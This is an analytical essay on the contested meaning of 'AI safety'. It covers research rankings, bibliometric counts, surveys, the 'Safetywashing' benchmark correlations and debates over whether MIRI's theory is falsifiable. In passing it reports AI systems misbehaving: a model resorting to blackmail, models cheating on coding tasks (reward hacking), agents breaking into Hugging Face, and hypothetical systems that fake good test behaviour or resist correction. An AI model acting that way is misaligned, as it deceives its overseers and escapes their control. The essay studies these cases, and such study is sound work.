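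Each of the three proposals had at least one author at an institute known for studying catastrophic risk: Baum's institute, CSER in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. This suggests that the wish for reconciliation was stronger on the catastrophic-risk side, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### Critch's scores

Critch rated ten areas of research by how much they would help "existential safety", roughly the prevention of AI risks as grave as human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had deferred to almost nobody in choosing them. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2020, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary.

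| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 |
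| Preference learning | 1 | 1 |

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms for making group decisions. In the table, "robustness" means robustness to distributional shift, as in "Concrete Problems", not resistance to attackers.

Critch rated fairness above robustness, the reverse of what most of the critics from 2016 to 2019 would have expected. Larks, for example, had distinguished the approach of "Concrete Problems" from work on bias and thought much better of it than of the bias work. Critch gave robustness a 1 because he expected companies to use progress in it mainly to release more AI products sooner. Companies had strong commercial reasons to fund the research themselves, and he thought robustness researchers seldom considered how society would use their work. His argument is close to Larks's suspicion that some safety work speeds up dangerous AI, but it also explains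 how this would happen.

He thought work on fairness made researchers practise encoding values that a whole society could accept, and made them pay attention to the society around their inventions. He hoped it might also make them more sensitive to unfair uses of power. He considered it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, so a field that took fairness seriously might oppose the early release of systems that would concentrate power in a few hands.

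Critch's last reason was political. Governments rarely require what companies can plausibly call impossible. Companies find a demand harder to dismiss if researchers have already published a method for meeting it, and each demand they meet makes regulating AI more normal. He thought fairness research had already begun to do this. The theorems of 2016 and 2017 complicate the argument, since they prove that one natural set of demands can't all be met together. But regulators can also use them to see which demands not to combine, and Critch insisted that researchers shouldn't exaggerate what their methods can do.

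Critch's case for fairness research depends almost entirely on how it changes researchers and institutions, rather than on its techniques. He admitted that most people in the field did not have extinction in mind. Nobody has shown that computer scientists who study fair lending become more cautious about releasing powerful AI, so the 6 he gave the field is best read as an expression of hope. His low scores are just as open to dispute. He gave preference learning a 1 because he argued that progress in alignment also speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves less time for treaties. A reader who thinks unaligned AI is the main danger would reject that reasoning and much of the ranking.

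### The quarrel since 2024

By early 2024 the American government had its own AI Safety Institute, whose mandate, as Albergotti described it, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Google had just been embarrassed by its image generator, which depicted America's founding fathers as black. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects and needed different names. He also went further than any of the critics of 2016 to 2019 had in writing, saying that people who worked on bias had mostly been scornful of extinction risk. His "guess" was that they were trying to broaden every term for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

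He offered no evidence of that motive, and a simpler explanation is that people worried about catastrophe had themselves broadened the term earlier. By contrast, Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that work on AI safety had always used a broad definition and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. "Always" is too strong, since the 2016 White House report still kept fairness separate from safety.

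Philosophers have since argued about what "AI safety" should mean, a question that doesn't depend on who used the term first. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. They think a good definition should explain why the field's existing projects belong together and should help people reduce harm. In their view, a definition limited to catastrophe fails the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present systems. It also hides the causes that different harms share. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

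Their definition would include most research on biased decisions, and they conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The definition leaves out some of what people call AI ethics, including work on whether an institution has the right to use an algorithm at all and probably the debate over whether anyone can measure fairness.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the worry about dilution. They argue that under the broad definition, research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't. This reply works if funders can tell which projects reduce the most harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume this when they imagine a broad field that ranks projects purely on merit. But the critics complained that outsiders couldn't tell. The commenter who feared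 a repeat of nanotechnology was describing a broad field whose funders judge projects by their label, and the paper doesn't compare that field with a narrow one.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, an AI ethics conference paper, Fearnley and Habli (2025) take no side on whether the broadening of "safety" is progress. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from psychology, where researchers had noticed that words for harm, such as "bullying", come to cover new kinds of behaviour and milder cases over time. They start from the engineering meaning of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. Compared with that meaning, "safety" in AI has spread to milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing, and to two new kinds, systemic injustice and existential risk.

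On this account, people worried about extinction are also newcomers to the word "safety", which would have surprised few of the engineers in Pittsburgh in 2016. But the result depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli chose the engineering definition partly because it is clear and industrial standards use it. A historian who started with the people who popularised "AI safety" around 2015 would find existential risk near the centre.

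Governments have meanwhile moved away from the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech. According to Nelson, the institute's focus had been narrow from the start, so the announcement may have changed its image more than its work. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Someone who attended a 2024 meeting of White House advisers had told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to see a broad "AI safety" as "woke AI". Britain's remark about bias fits that worry, but a government that wants a large AI industry also has other reasons to drop a word that suggests danger.

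## How much research called AI safety addressed catastrophic risk?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work on almost any harm from AI as safety research, while Yudkowsky wanted work on preventing extinction to have its own name. Anyone counting papers must choose a definition, and the result depends largely on that choice. In the two counts that use a broad definition, research aimed directly at catastrophe is a small part of AI safety. But those counts are weak evidence that near-term researchers took the name "AI safety", because many of the papers counted may never have used it. Surveys of researchers have a similar weakness, because their main question on "AI safety research" covers the work of both camps.

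### Three counts of papers

The narrowest count comes from *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020). "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel, who wanted to help donors compare organisations, included a paper only if it was motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributed something of substance. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern, which excluded most work on self-driving cars and adversarial examples. Larks, who gave them feedback, had applied much the same test in 2016.

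They aimed for full coverage only of formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with some focus on safety, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. They found about 360 of these, covering technical research, forecasting and governance. They also collected about 570 other items less systematically, including older work, blog posts and papers from elsewhere.

Whether the number of publications rose or fell depends on what one counts. The 17 organisations published 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a fall of almost a third that Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain. Across all organisations, the number of papers fell only from 92 to 82. When they added blog posts and other web content, the total rose from 125 to 161. They warned that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper, and that they had collected posts haphazardly.

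In the comments, a reader, evidently Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", questioned which papers the database included. It listed a paper on robust image recognition that Dan Hendrycks had written with people at DeepMind, but left out one he had published the same year without DeepMind co-authors, which had four times as many citations. Steinhardt also named two papers on verification, which here means proving that no permitted change to an input can alter a model's answer. He argued that if those didn't qualify, about half of DeepMind's papers shouldn't either, since they were on almost identical topics. Riedel replied that most of those DeepMind papers should probably be removed too.

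Steinhardt then said he suspected that the database would have included the same verification work if a few people at MIRI had done it and academics had ignored it. Riedel thought this possible, partly because MIRI would have explained in the paper how the work related to transformative AI. He added that such an explanation might also lead a non-expert to see a more substantial connection than there was. This is a small example of what the signal charge describes. Riedel had helped sort more than 1,500 papers and still couldn't always tell the two kinds of work apart, and a minister or a donor would presumably find it harder.

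Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, asked a much broader question, "How can we make AI safe for humans?" They searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics: AI ethics, AI policy, robustness, interpretability, fairness, value alignment, reward hacking, interruptibility, safe exploration, distributional shift and privacy. They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, but they didn't read all the papers.

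In the papers Juric and colleagues counted, the keyword "machine learning" appears on 3,052, "decision trees" on 1,017 and "fuzzy systems" on 929. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Juric and colleagues identified interruptibility and reward hacking as the topics most focused on long-term goals, and found that these received less attention than the others. Value alignment, which they considered the most important long-term topic, had been relatively obscure but was suddenly growing.

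Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) later had the opposite worry from Larks and the other critics. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they objected that people increasingly equated AI safety with existential risk, which might drive away researchers who cared about safety for other reasons. They searched two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following references from eleven influential papers. They kept 383 after removing those that were too specialised or did not give safe AI as a clear motivation.

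They sorted these papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest of the eight groups covered noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or blurred images. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction.

That ranking probably makes research on catastrophic risk look rarer than it was. Statisticians and engineers have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so the search was bound to find many of their papers. The review left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe often publish. MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its research by default. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put some research on catastrophe into other groups, such as work on systems whose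 goals don't match human preferences, which they put under "lack of control enforcement".

| Count | Papers | What qualified | Where catastrophic risk appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | About 360, from 2016 to 2020 | Work motivated by transformative AI | Throughout, by design |
| Juric and colleagues | Over 3,000, from 1985 to 2019 | Eleven topics in technical safety, ethics and policy | Mainly in a few of the smaller topics |
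| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, up to November 2023 | Mostly peer-reviewed work with safe AI as a stated aim | Most directly in the smallest of eight groups |

Dividing one of these totals by another would not give a meaningful percentage, because they cover different years and kinds of publication. Their definitions also differ widely. The Hendrycks study that Steinhardt said was missing from the first database tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. Riedel called it "very borderline" and expected to drop it, but it appears to be one of two papers chosen to represent the field's largest group in the 2025 review.

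The broad counts support part of the label charge, because most of the peer-reviewed research on making AI safe that was available in 2019 or 2023 concerned present systems. But the charge is also about who used the name "AI safety", and neither count searched for that phrase. Juric's team searched by topic, so a paper on explaining a bank's credit decisions could qualify even if its authors never considered it safety research. The 2025 review is better evidence because it required authors to say that safety motivated them, though an engineer can say that without claiming to belong to a field called AI safety.

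The counts also don't show that near-term work crowded out other safety research. Both broad studies found strong growth from about 2015 or 2016, and value alignment was among the topics that grew. Research on catastrophic risk could have become a smaller share of the total even as more people than ever worked on it.

### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest edition. The questions stayed almost the same from 2016 to 2023, so the answers are reasonably comparable.

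The surveys defined "AI safety research" as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Their examples included making models easier for people to interpret, formal verification, research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. Respondents said whether society should give such research more or less priority than it did. The share who wanted more was 48% in 2016, 69% in 2022, and 70% in 2023, the year covered by *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

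In a separate question about the alignment problem, respondents read an argument that Stuart Russell had published on Edge in 2014, about a system that pushes neglected variables to extreme values, and rated whether it pointed to an important problem. In 2016, 39% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But only about 8% said that working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 63% said it was less valuable.

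In the same year, among the same group of researchers, nearly half wanted society to do more AI safety research, while fewer than one in ten thought alignment deserved more work than the field's other problems. The two questions aren't directly comparable, since the first is about society's priorities and the second is about problems within AI. Still, the gap is too large to treat support for "AI safety research" as support for alignment. Under the survey's definition, someone who wanted medical software that doctors could interpret had good reason to support more safety research, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

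By 2023 more respondents took the problem seriously, with 54% calling it very important or among the most important. Most also expected it to be harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on. These views are consistent if, for instance, a researcher believes that nobody can make much progress on alignment until more advanced systems exist.

News coverage sometimes missed the distinction. Pillay (2024), reporting the 2023 results in *TIME*, wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". Only 70 per cent did, and readers who associated "AI safety" with extinction could easily have concluded that the whole profession wanted more work on preventing it. A commenter on Sharkey's proposal had predicted much the same confusion in 2017.

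The latest edition asked about extinction more directly. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported in Czech that AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered one question put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 18% on average, with a median of 10%. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part in the survey, and those worried about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The estimates also don't show what respondents wanted done about the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a different survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.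 That goes much further than calling for more safety research, and even MIRI's director had not asked the White House for it in 2016.

These surveys can't settle the signal charge, because only the first dates from the years of the dispute and the respondents were AI researchers, not the outsiders the charge is about. But the surveys show that even experts' support for "AI safety" didn't reliably indicate their support for work on alignment.

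### When a better model looks like a safer one

Counting papers and opinions doesn't show whether the research achieved anything. Developers often measure safety with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked how many scores on these benchmarks would improve anyway as models became generally more capable. If a score would, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published a widely signed statement on extinction risk in 2023.

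They first built a single capability score for each language model from twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of the twelve columns along which the models differed most, and took each model's value on it as its capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

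They then ranked the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows the procedure. When there are only two tests and their scores tend to rise together, principal component analysis gives them equal weight.

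| Invented model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.0 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 35 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.5 | 45 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | 60 | 50 |

Scores average 60 for knowledge and 40 for maths, with a standard deviation of about 14.1 on both. Model A is 20 points below average on each, or −1.41 after rescaling. Adding the two rescaled values and dividing by √2 gives a capability score of −2. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D are swapped, and the correlation is 90%. The correlation between capability and resistance to attack is −30%. A company that replaced A with E could announce that truthfulness had doubled without having worked on it. It couldn't claim a similar gain in resistance to attack, because E is slightly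 less resistant than A.

With real models, Ren's group treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These are some of the results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
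| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that users wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
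| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The group also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where they could estimate it, and usually found much the same pattern.

The choice of measure could greatly change how strongly a safety property correlated with accuracy. "Concrete Problems" had proposed training a speech recogniser so that its confidence matched its accuracy, a property called calibration. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy for chat models, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident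 and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Since lower scores are better, the more accurate model wrongly appears better calibrated.

The main fairness tests had low correlations with capability, and so did the tests in which an attacker searched for a model's weaknesses, although the critics of 2016 to 2019 might have expected fairness and robustness to be the subjects that gave a false impression of progress. The tests with high correlations included those of "alignment" and scalable oversight, the two areas in the study closest to what people worried about catastrophe wanted. ETHICS also correlated highly with capability. In 2018 Larks had complained of papers that would "just use ML to learn ethics", and the study found that a model's knowledge of ethics came largely with general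 ability. Tests of how models behave, such as the one for sycophancy, did not follow that pattern.

Ren and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that alignment theory was a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. MT-Bench measures whether a chatbot gives helpful answers over several turns, which is very different from MIRI's alignment problem and from Christiano's question of what a system is trying to do. The high correlation is good evidence that developers can raise such a score without solving either, but it doesn't show that the alignment problem is unimportant. The group also acknowledged that speculation had usefully identified some possible failures, including systems that resist correction.

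Ren's group proposed three reasons why people mislabel capability work as safety. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants from funders who care about safety, and readers assume that whatever a safety team publishes must be about safety. The commenter who brought up nanotechnology had feared the second. Steinhardt had suspected the third in the 2020 database, where he thought judging papers by motivation favoured well-known organisations. Ren's group didn't measure how common each reason was.

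### Does a high correlation make a test worthless?

A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug is better off if the model repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. Ren's group could accept this, because their advice is about where to spend effort. They argued that if bigger models will become more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse. This is again close to Larks's test, except that commercial progress takes the place of other researchers. But the advice depends on the trend continuing, and the alignment problem is partly a worry that it won't. A sufficiently capable system might score perfectly on a truthfulness test because it had learned what the testers wanted to hear.

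The correlations also compare different models, but researchers often test a new method on a single model, before and after applying it. A method that raises that model's TruthfulQA score has had an effect, even if a larger model would have scored higher still. Ren's group knew of this practice but thought it too weak a safeguard, because developers start using a benchmark to compare models once it becomes popular. They cited a bias test that included one set of questions only as a contrast with the real test, but Google DeepMind had reported results on that set as a measure of safety.

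As the group pointed out, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good. A test that gave models random scores would also have a low correlation. A strongly negative correlation can mean that a test measures little except capability. This is almost built into the biosecurity test, which consists of questions about dangerous biology and counts each correct answer against the model. The test is hard to use for false advertising because bigger models look worse on it, but it isn't independent of capability.

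None of this directly tests the work of 2016 to 2019, because the study's language models and many of its benchmarks came out in the 2020s. The closest evidence comes from 63 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Among them, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes was −41.8%. This kind of robustness was therefore not just a result of general progress, although it may still have been of little use against catastrophe.

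The group recommended that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark should also report its correlation with capability, and that designers should look for tests on which bigger models don't automatically do better. Ren and several others tried this for honesty in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK. It first establishes what a model appears to believe and then pressures it to say something else, which distinguishes dishonesty from mistakes. Larger models were more often correct but not more honest.

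## Was the theoretical alternative unfalsifiable?

Ren and colleagues had safety scores to examine, so they could show that many were misleading. Agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on ideal reasoning, produced no such scores, and people who preferred to study working systems doubted that anyone could tell whether it was succeeding. A common word for this worry is "unfalsifiable", which describes a claim that no possible observation could count against.

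The charge that the theory was unfalsifiable combines three complaints that need different answers. The first is that nobody can refute a forecast of catastrophe. The second is that theorists get no correction from experiments. The third came from some outsiders who studied the theory closely and said they couldn't judge whether it mattered for real AI systems. This third complaint did MIRI the most damage and has the best evidence behind it, but in 2016 it also applied to the claim that near-term work would help with more powerful systems later.

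### Who made the charge?

In *Superintelligence*, a talk given in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He was attacking Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, not MIRI's theorems, and he limited the claim to current technology, so it doesn't rule out later experiments. He thought people who become confident in preposterous conclusions through long chains of abstract reasoning shouldn't be running a culture. He wanted his industry to think about surveillance and how people use machine learning to exploit one another, so his priorities were closer to Kate Crawford's than to those of "Concrete Problems".

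The roboticist Rodney Brooks published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* on his website in September 2017, and MIT Technology Review ran a version the next month as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Brooks argued that people don't know the limits of a technology far beyond their own. Someone who has never seen an iPhone, and watches it give light without fire, might wonder whether it can also turn lead into gold. Once an imagined technology is indistinguishable from magic, he wrote, anything one says about it "is no longer falsifiable". He often met this problem in debates about AGI, where people told him that he didn't understand how powerful it would be, and he replied that this was not an argument.

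Others made milder complaints. In a 2016 submission to the White House that MIRI reprinted, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, advised against alarming language about runaway AI "in the absence of any quantifiable risk". Amodei had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work too far from any system he could examine. None of these people called agent foundations unfalsifiable. Open Philanthropy, the funder whose staff examined that research most closely, called it hard to evaluate.

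### Can anything refute a forecast of extinction?

Taken literally, the forecast that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone is falsifiable, since it would be wrong if someone built one and people survived. But that test would come too late to inform the decision to build it, and if the forecast is right, nobody will be left to record the result.

Cegłowski opened his talk with a case in which scientists had to rely on theory because a test could be disastrous. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they did the calculations and judged the margin of safety satisfactory. Cegłowski pointed out that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. His example supports both sides. It shows that people sometimes have to rely on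 theory, but the physicists' theory had already been successfully tested in other settings, and no theory of superintelligence has been.

In MIRI's January 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Matthew Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". But he thought the right amount of experiment depended on how bad a failure would be. A child can test any idea about sandcastles with little to lose, whereas an aircraft designer who tests a bad idea may kill the pilot. Existential risks are the extreme case, so Gray thought people had to rely heavily on argument, though he wanted them to test whatever they could.

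Gray also listed five beliefs and said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped holding them. One was that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Another was that companies have strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that roughly maximise whatever objective they are given. Observations could count against both. By naming these beliefs in advance, Gray gave critics specific claims to test, even if they cannot test the final forecast.

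Putting a number on the forecast doesn't make it much easier to check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the chance of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. No comparable records exist for civilisations that built superintelligence. Whether people survive or go extinct, the outcome wouldn't strictly prove a 10% or 90% estimate of extinction wrong.

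### The charge in 2025 and 2026

The accusation returned in a stronger form after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compared the book's method to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the question. They partly acknowledge this by opening with the remark that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

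Barnett and colleagues wanted the theory to make testable predictions about systems that came before superintelligence, and argued that without any it would be "functionally unfalsifiable". They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual unfriendly superintelligence. Millions of people use AI models every day in situations the models never met in training, yet hardly anyone catches a model plotting to kill everybody. In the passage they quote, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly conversation is little evidence of a model's motives because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could say the same about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might come from generosity or be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should take the plot seriously without specific evidence of one.

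A little probability theory helps to locate the disagreement. Let *D* be the hypothesis that a model has dangerous goals, *H* the hypothesis that it is harmless, and *E* the observation that it behaves well. Then

P(*D* | *E*) / P(*H* | *E*) = P(*D*) / P(*H*) × P(*E* | *D*) / P(*E* | *H*)

The left side gives the odds of danger after the observation, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before it. If a dangerous model would behave just as well as a harmless one, the last fraction is 1, and good behaviour doesn't change the odds. Nice-looking cookies don't change the odds of poisoning either, since a competent poisoner would also bring them. People eat the cookies because they already thought poisoning extremely unlikely, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares don't start out thinking dangerous goals are unlikely. The cookie example therefore depends mostly on a different starting estimate,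 and it doesn't by itself show that their theory is unfalsifiable.

But the equation also shows how a pessimist could make the theory testable. Suppose someone starts with even odds and says that a dangerous model would show signs of danger in one conversation out of 1,000, while a harmless one never would. After 1,000 independent conversations with no incident, the last fraction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the probability of danger has fallen from 50% to about 27%. After 5,000 it is below 1%. A pessimist who won't name any such rate, for any kind of test, has protected the belief from evidence. Saying that the rate is zero until the model could win a fight does name a rate, but that rate makes all earlier good behaviour uninformative.

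Barnett and colleagues weren't entirely consistent about whether the theory makes predictions. The book's online appendix lists evidence for "alien drives" in present models, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the antisemitic outbursts of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, so the list supports the opposite theory. If it does, the theory of alien drives predicts different behavior, and observations can count against it.

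Barnett and his co-authors make a better point about how Yudkowsky and Soares have handled evidence over the years. They say the pair didn't foresee language models or expect systems this capable to be so easy to make friendly, and that whenever something new seemed to contradict the pair's theory, the two said it had always allowed for it. People can check this charge by reading what the two wrote beforehand. On reward hacking, at least, the record favours Yudkowsky, who co-wrote MIRI's 2016 warning about it. But "Concrete Problems" contained the same warning, so this can't show that MIRI's deeper pessimism was right.

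In a forum thread where Barnett made a shorter version of the complaint, one participant replied that a prediction can only be tested against someone else's. For example, people who expect a dog in a burning house to die can be proved wrong by the fire going out, if their opponents expected it to go out. But a growing fire doesn't support them over opponents who also expected it to grow and think the dog will somehow survive. On this view, pessimists about AI had made plenty of testable predictions against people who thought AGI impossible in their lifetimes, but few against optimists who also expected powerful AI agents. The optimists' forecasts were equally hard to test against the pessimists'. Another participant objected that a theory compatible with any colour of sky is empty whatever its rivals predict. By that standard test, the forecast of extinction isn't empty, but it is very hard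 to check in time.

When an essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, a commenter complained that they would accept only empirical evidence. The complaint isn't quite fair, because much of the essay is theoretical argument. It argues, for instance, that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to think engineers get only "one try" at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that period, engineers could find and correct faults. A critic on another forum replied that engineers would still face one critical try, even after succeeding with weak models.

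OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after the essay appeared, and the incident hasn't settled the matter. Yudkowsky could cite it as a case of AI systems overriding the limits people set for them. Barnett could say that the agents' focus on a scorer was reward hacking, which he and his co-authors had listed as a plausible risk. He could add that engineers are now correcting the fault. Neither side had said beforehand what such an incident would mean.

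### What correction does a theorist get?

The complaint about missing experiments applies to MIRI's mathematics more directly than the complaint about forecasts, but other people can still find mistakes in a mathematician's proofs. Yudkowsky, quoted by Gray, explained that MIRI often imagined computers with unlimited power because this made an idea simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where a colleague could point to the error. He contrasted this with a vague claim that some combination of machine learning algorithms will probably do the job, which nobody can show is wrong.

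MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, shows how far this kind of checking goes. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published it in 2016, and it deals with uncertainty about mathematical facts. For example, if nobody has calculated a particular digit of π, 10% seems a sensible probability that it is a 7, even though a computer could find the digit in principle. Ordinary probability theory can't justify that 10%, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one already accepts, including every digit of π.

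Garrabrant's group imagined a market with a contract for each mathematical statement. The contract pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Suppose contracts that say an uncalculated digit is a 7 keep selling for 50 cents. A trader who sells one for each of 1,000 digits takes in $500, then pays out about $100 once the digits are known, because about 100 of them are 7s. The trader makes about $400 and can repeat the trade. To prevent this, the market price has to move towards 10 cents, unless somebody finds a pattern in the digits that allows a better guess.

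The definition generalises from this example. A market is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a feasible amount of computation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can set prices that meet this condition, and that the condition implies many other reasonable properties. Larks called the paper "very impressive". Anyone with the training can check the proof, so the result is as open to refutation as any other theorem.

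The proof does not show how the theorem bears on AI safety. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and a powerful AI does not have to reason like this market. If the first dangerous systems are neural networks that handle uncertainty in some other way, logical induction could be correct but of no use in making them safe.

MIRI's staff gave two main reasons for working on such questions anyway. Andrew Critch gave one in his 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI excerpted. He observed that machine learning had recently advanced by turning away from theory, because building something and seeing what happens is often faster than working out the result from first principles. He had no objection to this approach for the time being, but thought it unfit for the final development of superintelligent machines. He wanted researchers to start on a theory that would let them reason about such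 a machine before running it, "even in testing phases". He also wanted them to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

Critch's argument shows why a theory would be valuable, but not that agent foundations was the right one. His advice about breaking into one's own systems would apply just as well to adversarial attacks on image classifiers.

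Yudkowsky gave the other reason for studying unrealistic agents in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people build rockets without knowing Newton's mechanics. A sceptic asks why a researcher is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, when no one plans to travel by cannonball. She answers that she is confused about how things move through space, and that someone who can't solve the simple case has no hope of aiming a rocket at the Moon. Similarly, MIRI studied unrealistic agents because it was confused about what good reasoning is and expected that confusion to cause errors in real designs.

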